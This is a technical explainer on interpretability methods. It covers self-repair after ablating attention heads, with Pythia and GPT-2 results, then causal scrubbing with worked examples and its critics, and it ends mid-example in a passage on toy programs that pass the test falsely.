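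Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured how the backup heads compensate on their own prompts. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*, and it affects any test that judges a component by the effect of removing it.

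### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the final score while everything else stays fixed. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can calculate this by converting the component's term into logits. The *total effect* is how much the score changes when the experimenter ablates the component and lets the rest of the network run on. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

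$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct answer's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. The same subtraction works for a logit difference.

In an invented network, head A contributes 2.0 of a 3.0 logit difference. When the experimenter ablates A, later parts of the network add back 1.4, so the logit difference falls by only 0.6, to 2.4. Self-repair is the actual change minus the change expected without compensation, or −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

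Suppose an explainer correctly claims that head A supplies most of the logit difference, and the test for necessity is whether ablating A removes at least half of it. If the ablation removes only 20%, the true claim fails the test.

Self-repair can also make a false claim pass. Suppose the 1.4 comes from a single backup head, B, which contributes nothing while A works. A circuit that contains A but not B scores 100% for faithfulness, because ablating B along with the rest of the complement does not reduce performance. If the explainer claims that this circuit contains everything the network can use for the task, the claim passes even though it is false. A completeness test would expose the omission, because removing A would lower the circuit to 1.0 but the network only to 2.4.

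The explanation can leave out B if it only describes the undamaged network, but the omission is a mistake if someone uses the circuit to predict the result of an edit, for example by deleting A and expecting the behaviour to disappear.

### From GPT-2 to larger models and ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks with backups. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

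McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers.

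The network compensated for the ablation in two ways. First, in one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. This is known as the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. Second, late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

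Rushing and Nanda tested whether networks also compensate for the loss of single heads on ordinary text. They resampled one head at a time in models ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, using a million tokens of training text for the smaller models. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network added back more than the head had contributed, so the ablation improved the prediction.

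Rushing and Nanda were still fairly optimistic about finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. An ablation is likely to misclassify only the borderline components. This argument is less reassuring for the indirect-object task, where ablating the three heads that matter most for the output changed so little.

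### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair needs no other component to change its output. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a normalisation step divides the stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

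$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the right answer has a logit of 12, the ablation removes a direct effect of 1, and $S/S'$ is 1.05. The logit changes by 0.05 × 12 − 1.05 × 1 = −0.45, so normalisation alone hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

How often the normalisation factor shrinks depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been helping. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no other component came after that head.

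Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% before averaging, because the raw percentages were too extreme, and they regard the result as a rough indication. They also describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity, so it is best not to rely on the number.

Other repair comes from components that normally work against the ablated head. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. If the experimenter removes the early component, the later one has nothing to subtract, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this repair to a few neurons in the last MLP layer. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in that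 layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ between prompts, so an explainer can't simply add a fixed list of them to the circuit.

GPT-2's negative name movers work similarly, because they lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding input from an ABC prompt. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names. Ablating the name movers therefore also removes much of the suppression of the right answer.

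Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these sources in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on the indirect-object task. When they zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name, the network made up for 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and the net response of all the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

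### When the replacement value triggers the backup

Redwood Research used an imaginary network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, to argue that zero and mean ablation can hide a component's importance. The network normally computes its output from M1 and M2. Because its developers trained it with dropout, it has learned to use M3 when M2 is switched off. M2's average output is zero, so zero and mean ablation of M2 are the same.

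| Run | Output of M2 | Role of M3 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Right value for this input | Unused | Normal |
| M2 zeroed | Zero | Replaces M2 | Almost normal |
| M2 resampled | Value from another input | Unused | Significantly worse |

Zero ablation makes M2 look irrelevant because M3 takes over when M2 outputs zero. A resampled value looks like normal output, so the network keeps using M2 and gets the wrong information. Redwood Research conceded that the example was somewhat unrealistic.

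Resampling doesn't prevent self-repair in real models. McGrath et al. found self-repair while resampling, and so did Rushing and Nanda. The reason may be that some heads, such as the negative name movers, depend on how strongly earlier heads have promoted a particular name. Replacing an earlier head's output with its value from an unrelated prompt removes that support just as a zero does.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the three kinds of replacement on a common scale. They asked language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

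$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement in the pair. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing 3 with the midpoint, 2, is a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, which pushes the network further towards "false" than the false statement would. Zero ablation can therefore do much more than delete information, and how much more depends on the neuron and the pair of statements. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair.

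### Switching on or letting go

The word "backup" suggests a component that sits idle until it is needed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the supposed backups are active all along. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false signal. They changed these neurons by different doses and measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons or parts of attention heads, contributed to the right answer. If a unit switched on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, over the normal range of activations, the contributions roughly followed straight lines:

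$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and negative for 52 of those 68. Units with a negative slope oppose the main neurons in the intact network, and deleting the main signal removes that opposition. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

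Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has one explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. But the units came from a list selected for links to words about truth and falsity, the main experiment covered one task, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the repair Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results may still be compatible, because giving a neuron its value from a nearly identical prompt should shrink the residual stream much less than removing a whole head.

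Correction between layers also occurs without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). In those models, a layer's direct effect can overstate its final contribution. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so this kind of correction can't explain the backup name movers.

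A mismatch between patching and deletion doesn't prove that the network repaired anything. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one component reverses the network's decision but deleting any one doesn't, although the network has no repair mechanism. As a simple invented example, suppose a network answers "yes" when the outputs of two components add up to more than 0.5. If each contributes 1, deleting one leaves a total of 1, so the answer is still "yes". Patching in −1 from a "no" prompt gives a total of 0, so the answer changes to "no". The other component contributes 1 in both tests, so it isn't compensating for the deletion.

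### Does repair weaken as models grow?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 from the logit difference. They then measured how far the logit difference actually fell on 2,000 new prompts. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

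| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Actual fall | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the logit difference rose. An ablation test would therefore suggest that these heads were useless or slightly harmful in the three smaller models. It would show that they helped in the three larger models, but would still understate how much.

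One reason for the change is that the larger models have less suppression to release. Suppressing heads lower the intact logit difference by an amount equal to about 25% of its value in the smallest model, but only 5% in the largest. Backup heads still matter at 12 billion parameters, where the fall grew from 0.58 to 0.88 when the team held selected backups at their normal outputs. But the response involved many more heads than in the 1-billion-parameter model, and the team suspects some of the heads' changes cancelled out.

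*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) suggests the opposite for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. Ablating the five strongest removed up to 63.7% of this ability in some models, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The paper calls this compensation, but it could also be redundancy, with many other heads already doing the same job before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads aren't self-repaired. So the decline in the Pythia models, which also appeared in the OPT family, may be specific to retrieving names. Even 12 billion parameters is small for a current language model.

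### The cost of finding the backups

Measuring direct effects is the remedy that takes the least compute, because one run gives the direct effect of every component. Later compensation can't hide a head's contribution, since the experimenter measures it before any ablation. But direct effects miss components that act through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones. Experimenters can also ablate a component while holding normalisation, or all later components, at their normal values. This prevents repair but also blocks the component's normal routes to the output.

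Ablating sets of components can reveal backups, but the number of sets grows very quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. An exhaustive search for a group of 11 heads, the size of the three name movers and eight backups combined, would have to try about nine quadrillion sets. Completeness tests face the same problem. Choosing a very large set avoids the search but gives little detail. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that ablating one group of heads in Pythia-2.8B destroyed 97.1% of the ability to continue repeated sequences, but the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads.

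Gong and colleagues reduced the search by starting from a known set of main heads, $\mathcal{S}$. They ablated each remaining head $u$ twice, once with the main heads working and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } \mathcal{S} - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } \mathcal{S}$$

A backup scores highly because its effect grows when the main heads are ablated. For the indirect-object circuit, scoring all 141 candidates takes 284 evaluations, two for each candidate and two shared ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the ranking scored 0.94 at separating the eight known backups from other heads. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67. When the team froze normalisation, the ranking's result rose to 0.98, so normalisation wasn't the source of the signal.

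The method was less decisive in other tests. Across 12 further tests covering four kinds of head, its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed an induction circuit better than random heads did, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also requires already knowing the main heads. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score for finding the backups fell to 0.40, below chance. An explainer that overlooks a main head because the network repairs its loss therefore can't use the method to find that head's backups.

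Gong and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the name movers from both the network and the circuit and comparing how far the logit difference fell in each. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, and adding the eight heads their method ranked highest reduced it to 0.24. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the name movers were removed reduced it further, to 0.18. But when each selection was ablated along with the name movers, the method's selection better reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups. A less accurate list of backups can therefore score better on a completeness test that removes only one set of heads.

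## Causal scrubbing of a parenthesis checker and of induction heads

In a completeness test, the experimenter chooses which heads to remove, and that choice can determine the result. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing so that the explanation determines the interventions. The experimenter works out every replacement that would be harmless if the explanation were true, makes them all in the same run, and measures how much worse the network performs. Ablating everything outside a circuit only tests whether the circuit is sufficient, but causal scrubbing can also test claims about what each component does.

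### Two graphs and a mapping

The explainer first has to state the explanation in three parts:

- The network as a graph. Each node is a computation, such as one attention head, and arrows show which outputs feed into which nodes. The graph also includes the right answer for each input (the label) and the *loss*, a number that measures how bad the network's prediction is.
- The interpretation as a second, usually smaller graph. Its nodes compute things a person can describe, such as whether a number is above 3.
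- A mapping that pairs each node of the interpretation with a node of the network. Any part of the network left without a partner is, according to the explanation, unimportant.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and outputs true or false. Components A, B and C feed into D, which produces the output. The interpretation pairs A with the test $z_1 > 3$, B with the test $z_2 > 3$, and D with the claim that at least one of those tests is true. It has no node for C and does not use $z_3$.

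This explanation permits two kinds of swap. The experimenter can replace a component's activation with its activation on another input if the interpretation gives the paired node the same value on both. For example, $z_1$ is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's two activations should be interchangeable. D's should be too, because the answer is true both times. B's should not be, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't.

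The experimenter can also replace anything unimportant with its value on any input. This includes C, as well as the $z_2$ and $z_3$ that A receives, since A is supposed to depend only on $z_1$.

The mapping pairs A with a test but doesn't specify which activation stands for "true". Causal scrubbing therefore can't distinguish this explanation from one in which A tests whether $z_1$ is 3 or less and D reverses the result, because both allow the same swaps.

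### One run by hand

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each component that matters, it picks a random input that the interpretation treats as equivalent to the reference input at that point. It then does the same for whatever feeds into that component, using the newly picked input as the reference. The run below starts from (5, 6, 7), whose label is "true", and uses invented random picks.

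| Component | What has to match | Input picked | Numbers the component receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | $z_1$ or $z_2$ above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | Only the outputs of A, B and C |
| A | $z_1$ above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 9, 1) |
| B | $z_2$ not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 6) | (9, 3, 8) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 2, 9) | (1, 2, 9) |

A keeps only the 4 from its picked input, and its other two numbers come from another random input. B keeps only the 3. The experimenter then runs the network forwards with these numbers and compares D's output with the original label. None of these numbers come from (5, 6, 7), but if the explanation is right, A outputs true, B outputs false, and D still outputs true.

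Suppose A actually tests whether $z_1$ is above 6. On the original input the network still gives the right answer, because B receives a 6. In the scrubbed run A receives 4 and B receives 3, so both output false and the network gets the answer wrong. Ablating C and $z_3$, the only parts outside the proposed circuit, would not have exposed this mistake in the explanation.

The experimenter repeats the procedure from many starting inputs and averages the loss. Redwood Research proved that the procedure mixes inputs as randomly as possible while still giving every node of the interpretation its usual combinations of values.

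All the unimportant inputs to one component come from the same random example, while different components get different examples. Otherwise the result would depend on how the explainer drew the graph, for instance on whether they drew an attention layer as one node or several.

The method can be slow because the algorithm visits a component once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. It also needs suitable data. If the interpretation depends on a particular first name at three positions and a particular surname at three others, the dataset may contain only one such text. The experimenter then has nothing to swap it with and cannot test the claim.

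### Loss recovered

Redwood Research turned the average loss into a score called *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{intact}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{intact}}$ is the network's normal loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its average loss after the swaps. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the unmodified network's loss when the labels are randomly reassigned, so that its predictions are unrelated to the labels used to score them. An explanation scores 100% if $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ equals $L_{\text{intact}}$, and 0% if it equals $L_{\text{shuffled}}$.

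The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it isn't a true fraction. Redwood Research describes it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. The zero point is also very low, because a confident network with shuffled labels is often confidently wrong, which gives a higher loss than a calibrated guess that ignores the input.

An explanation on which every detail of the network matters allows no swaps, so it scores 100%. This is like treating the entire network as a circuit. A score therefore needs to be reported along with how much of the network's detail matters according to the explanation.

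### The case for resampling

Chan and colleagues replaced the values of unimportant components with values from other inputs, rather than with zeros or means, because people who call a component unimportant usually mean only that its output carries no relevant information. If they meant that no later part of the network uses the output, a fair test would be to replace it with an enormous number, which would break almost any network.

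Redwood Research also objected that replacing a component's output with a constant has unpredictable effects on the score. For example, if a component outputs only −1 or 1, its mean can be 0, a value the network never encountered in training.

Suppose the network's prediction rises by 2 whenever that component outputs 0, even though the component is irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation then doubles the error on data where the network's predictions are normally 2 too high, and eliminates it where they are normally 2 too low. Resampling avoids both results because it uses only the values −1 and 1.

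A constant also removes variation on which the rest of the network may depend, as in Redwood's imaginary network with a dropout-trained backup module.

These arguments concern the replacement value, so they apply to ordinary ablation as much as to causal scrubbing. But resampling can also push a network towards a specific wrong answer, as the football, baseball and basketball circuit showed. This may partly explain a low score.

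### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each and classified 99.99% of random test sequences correctly.

A balanced sequence has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones when counting from the right. The sequence "())(" has two of each but fails the second condition because its last parenthesis is an opening one.

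According to the team's explanation from earlier work, two heads check the count and whether the sequence begins with an opening parenthesis, and a third head checks the order. This explanation recovered 93% of the loss. The team then added claims about how the heads perform these checks.

| Claims tested together | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads check the count and the first symbol; a third checks the order | 93% |
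| The same, and the first two heads get the share of opening parentheses from one first-layer head | 88% |
| The first claim, and the third head checks the order at every position separately | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

The score fell because each added claim permits more swaps. In the final version, a single run can combine activations from 51 different inputs, and 42 of those feed the third head, one for each position. That head responds to a sign of imbalance anywhere in the sequence. If 2% of the replacements carried a false sign of imbalance, about 55% of balanced sequences would receive at least one among 40 positions, so a small inaccuracy in the claim can lower the score a lot.

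The scores are also less sensitive to some mistakes than one might expect. An earlier version of the explanation left out the check on the first symbol and still recovered 88%. The team remarked that they could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing. Most sequences that pass the count also begin correctly, so the wrong description of the two heads permits mostly the same swaps as the right one. When the team replaced the first-layer head's output to those two heads with a random value, the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

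Even the 72% score makes the explanation look better than it is. The intact network's loss was 0.0003, the loss with shuffled labels was 4.30, and the loss under the full explanation was 1.22. Since 26% of the test sequences were balanced, a program that ignored the sequence and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of about 0.57 and scored 87%.

The team conceded that its scrubbed network did worse than a constant guess, but still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network remained very confident, so its mistakes were heavily penalized, and the team expected it to do much better than the constant guess once its confidence was adjusted. This is plausible, but it also means that the 72% depends heavily on the scrubbed network's confidence, which the explanation did not address.

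### Induction heads

The second test concerned a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) starts from the standard account of how such a model continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text has mentioned "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and now reaches "Mrs. Durs". A head in the first layer has copied "urs" to the position of "ley". At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that copy and predicts the token there, "ley".

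An attention head does this by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier one and copying a *value* where they match. In the standard account, the query and the value come straight from the tokens, and the key comes only from the first-layer head that looks one token back.

The experimenters tested each claim alone and then all three together, using text ending in a token after which repetition tends to help predict the next token. The scale differed from the parenthesis checker's, with 0% set at the loss when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text (0.213) and 100% at the intact model's loss (0.160). The table shows the results for the simple account and five refinements.

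| Version of the explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head on nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
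| Adds exceptions to looking one token back | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account failed mainly because it left out two pathways. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and so transform it predictably, and the induction heads use the result. The induction heads also match several tokens at once, since "D" followed by "urs" is better evidence of a repetition than "urs" alone. Adding these two pathways raised the score from 35% to 76%.

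The step to 91% was less of an achievement, because the score rose when the explanation no longer covered what four of the heads attend to. Three of them are first-layer heads that mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. In a text about American politics, for example, one attended from "Democratic" to every earlier "Democratic". Replacing these heads' attention patterns with patterns from another text therefore hurt the model's performance. To avoid this, the experimenters did not scrub these three heads or the head that looks one token back.

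They then made a more specific claim. In the first layer, a head has only the tokens themselves to read, so attending to another "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to the current one. The three heads should therefore behave as if they attended only to the current token. To test this, the experimenters split each head's output into two terms:

$$\text{output} = \text{output if it attended only to the current token} + \text{remainder}$$

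They kept the first term and took the remainder from another text. They also went back to scrubbing the head that attends to the previous token. The score fell from 91% to 86%, but the explanation was more informative about the network. A search that selected the highest-scoring version would have chosen the earlier one.

The last refinement added a list of exceptions for the head that usually attends to the previous token. This head behaves differently around quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at full stops or the word "to". The experimenters sorted positions into typical and atypical, and allowed swaps within each group. They called this sorting "clearly somewhat wrong", since the exceptions differ from one another, but it raised the score to 89%.

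Most of these versions specified only where information comes from. Each node of the interpretation passed on everything it received, so the experimenters swapped unimportant parts but not equivalent ones. Even a score near 90% therefore doesn't show what the heads compute from the information they get. When Redwood's team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original induction-head paper, they predicted the simple account's low score roughly correctly.

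### Networks trained to have small circuits

An explanation might do better under scrubbing if the network were easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by a team at OpenAI, describes models trained on Python code in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its mean value over the training text. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network of similar ability.

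One circuit determines whether the network closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and nine connections. An early layer marks where the string opened and which type of quotation mark opened it, and a later attention head attends to that position and copies the type. Circuits like this still perform the task after mean ablation of the rest of the network, and the network does badly after mean ablation of the circuit.

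The team nevertheless states that its circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". The problem appears with both kinds of swap. If a neuron's activation means only "string" or "not a string", any two activations with the same meaning should be interchangeable. The team tested this by forcing every activation in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still perform many tasks, but not others. Some neurons carry information in how strongly they activate. One, for example, has different activation levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

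Replacing the unimportant parts with values seen in training, instead of their mean, was also much harder to pass in early experiments.

The team still defends mean ablation. An unnatural mean value matters only if the circuit depends on the parts outside it. In that case it should usually hurt performance, so it is more likely to make a good circuit look bad than a bad one look good. Removing the circuit and checking that performance collapses partly guards against a hidden dependence on variation outside the circuit.

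This answers Redwood's objections reasonably well for a circuit chosen in advance. The answer is weaker for a circuit found by search, because a search that optimises performance under mean ablation can settle on a circuit that happens to benefit from the fixed means. The team thinks that full confidence will eventually require some variant of causal scrubbing. Its sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so they offer no direct way to explain a frontier model.

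### What a low score means

The inventors of causal scrubbing later disagreed about their own results. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, commented under Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. Given the scores they had, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough for use in AI safety or so incomplete as to be worthless.

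In a later, firmer review, he thought that nobody had yet produced very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy examples, and doubted that researchers ever would. The results had helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability research, and he was glad they had.

Lawrence Chan, another co-author, agreed that poor scores were one reason few people had adopted the method, but pointed to successes on small networks. He had written his own version of the test and applied it to an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2). The explanation held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles.

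Chan's examples are consistent with Shlegeris's verdict, which excluded toy networks. They show that a correct explanation can score well, so the method can be satisfied. It is still unknown whether larger networks have explanations that good. The sparse models are the most favourable later case here, since their developers trained them to be explainable, but their circuits still fall short of that standard.

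Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself. One reader of the original post worried that causal scrubbing set the bar too high. Redwood Research acknowledged that it was inconsistent to permit a swap only when the interpretation gave exactly the same value on both inputs, while accepting explanations whose scores were far from perfect. For example, if a component tracks the share of opening parentheses, swapping a value of 0.50 for 0.51 should make little difference, but the rules forbid it. Small errors also compound across dozens of swaps. Both problems make it hard to infer from the 72% figure how much of an explanation is wrong. Some false explanations also pass the test, so a high score does not guarantee that an explanation is correct.

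Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a related shift away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems on which it could measure practical progress.

One of the sparse circuits does well by Shlegeris's standard. It determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The OpenAI team realized that a long enough list would dilute this average and cause the network to close a nested list as if it were flat. The complete network made this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

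## Small programs for which causal scrubbing accepts a false explanation

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on programs of one or two lines instead of trained networks, because false passes are easiest to study in a computation simple enough to check by hand. Causal scrubbing works on any computation that can be drawn as a graph, so a false explanation of a network can also pass if one of a program can. Scheurer and colleagues make no claim about how often this happens in real networks.

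### Adding four digits

They began with a case where the method works, a program that adds four digits from left to right, as $((x_0+x_1)+x_2)+x_3$. The team wrote 24 explanations of it, one for each order in which a program could add the digits. All 24 give the right total, so the output alone can't distinguish them, but they assign different partial sums to the intermediate steps.

For the digits 4, 9, 6 and 1, the first step outputs 13 and the total is 20. Suppose the explanation is that the first step adds the first and third digits, which make 10. The experimenter may then replace the 13 with the first step's output on any input whose first and third digits also make 10, such as 7, 2, 3 and 5. That output is 9, so the total drops from 20 to 16.

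The team resampled 10,000 times and measured a mean squared error of 0 for the true order and 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits in the explanation correctly made no difference, because $x_0+x_1 = x_1+x_0$. Any other change of order raised the error, and the error grew as more steps in the explanation were wrong.

### Errors that cancel

The next program receives two bits and is supposed to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Instead, it just returns the first bit. The false explanation is that it returns the second bit. If that were true, the first bit wouldn't matter, so the experimenter may swap in any input with the same second bit.

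| Input | Right answer | Program's output | Error | Output after scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the program worse on 00 and 10 and better on 01 and 11, so the average error does not change. The simulation gave 0.51 rather than 0.5, which the team attributes to sampling noise. Scheurer and colleagues call this *cancellation* and count the result as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined, because shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5 and the formula for loss recovered then divides zero by zero. One could also object that a program no better than chance has no performance to explain.

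Their other example avoids both problems. The input is three digits followed by a number that is either −1 or 1, and the program should output the sum of all four. It outputs the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. According to the false explanation, the last number is irrelevant, and the experimenter may replace it with the last number of another input. Half the time the replacement is the same as the original, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which lowers the output by 2 and happens to correct it. In the remaining quarter 1 replaces −1, and the error grows to 4. The mean is

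$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 = 2$$

Shuffled labels give an error of 6.0, so the explanation recovers exactly 100% of the loss, although the program does use the last number.

The explanation's score depends on the choice of metric. With squared errors, the intact program would score 4 and the scrubbed one 6, because the occasional error of 4 would count as 16. But the explanation would still recover about 96% of the loss, since the last number varies much less than the digits do. A researcher with a threshold of 95% would therefore accept the false explanation under either metric.

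Cancellation requires a program that makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve an answer that is already perfect. The parenthesis checker was too accurate for much cancellation to be possible. Much more is possible in a language model predicting ordinary text, since even a very good model often can't predict the next word with certainty. Scheurer and colleagues advise particular caution with models that generalise poorly.

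### A guessing game

Redwood Research published a more extreme example when it introduced the method. A model receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that is practically unpredictable without doing the calculation. Half the rounds are EASY and half are HARD, and the model may answer "0", "1" or "I don't know".

| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
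|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
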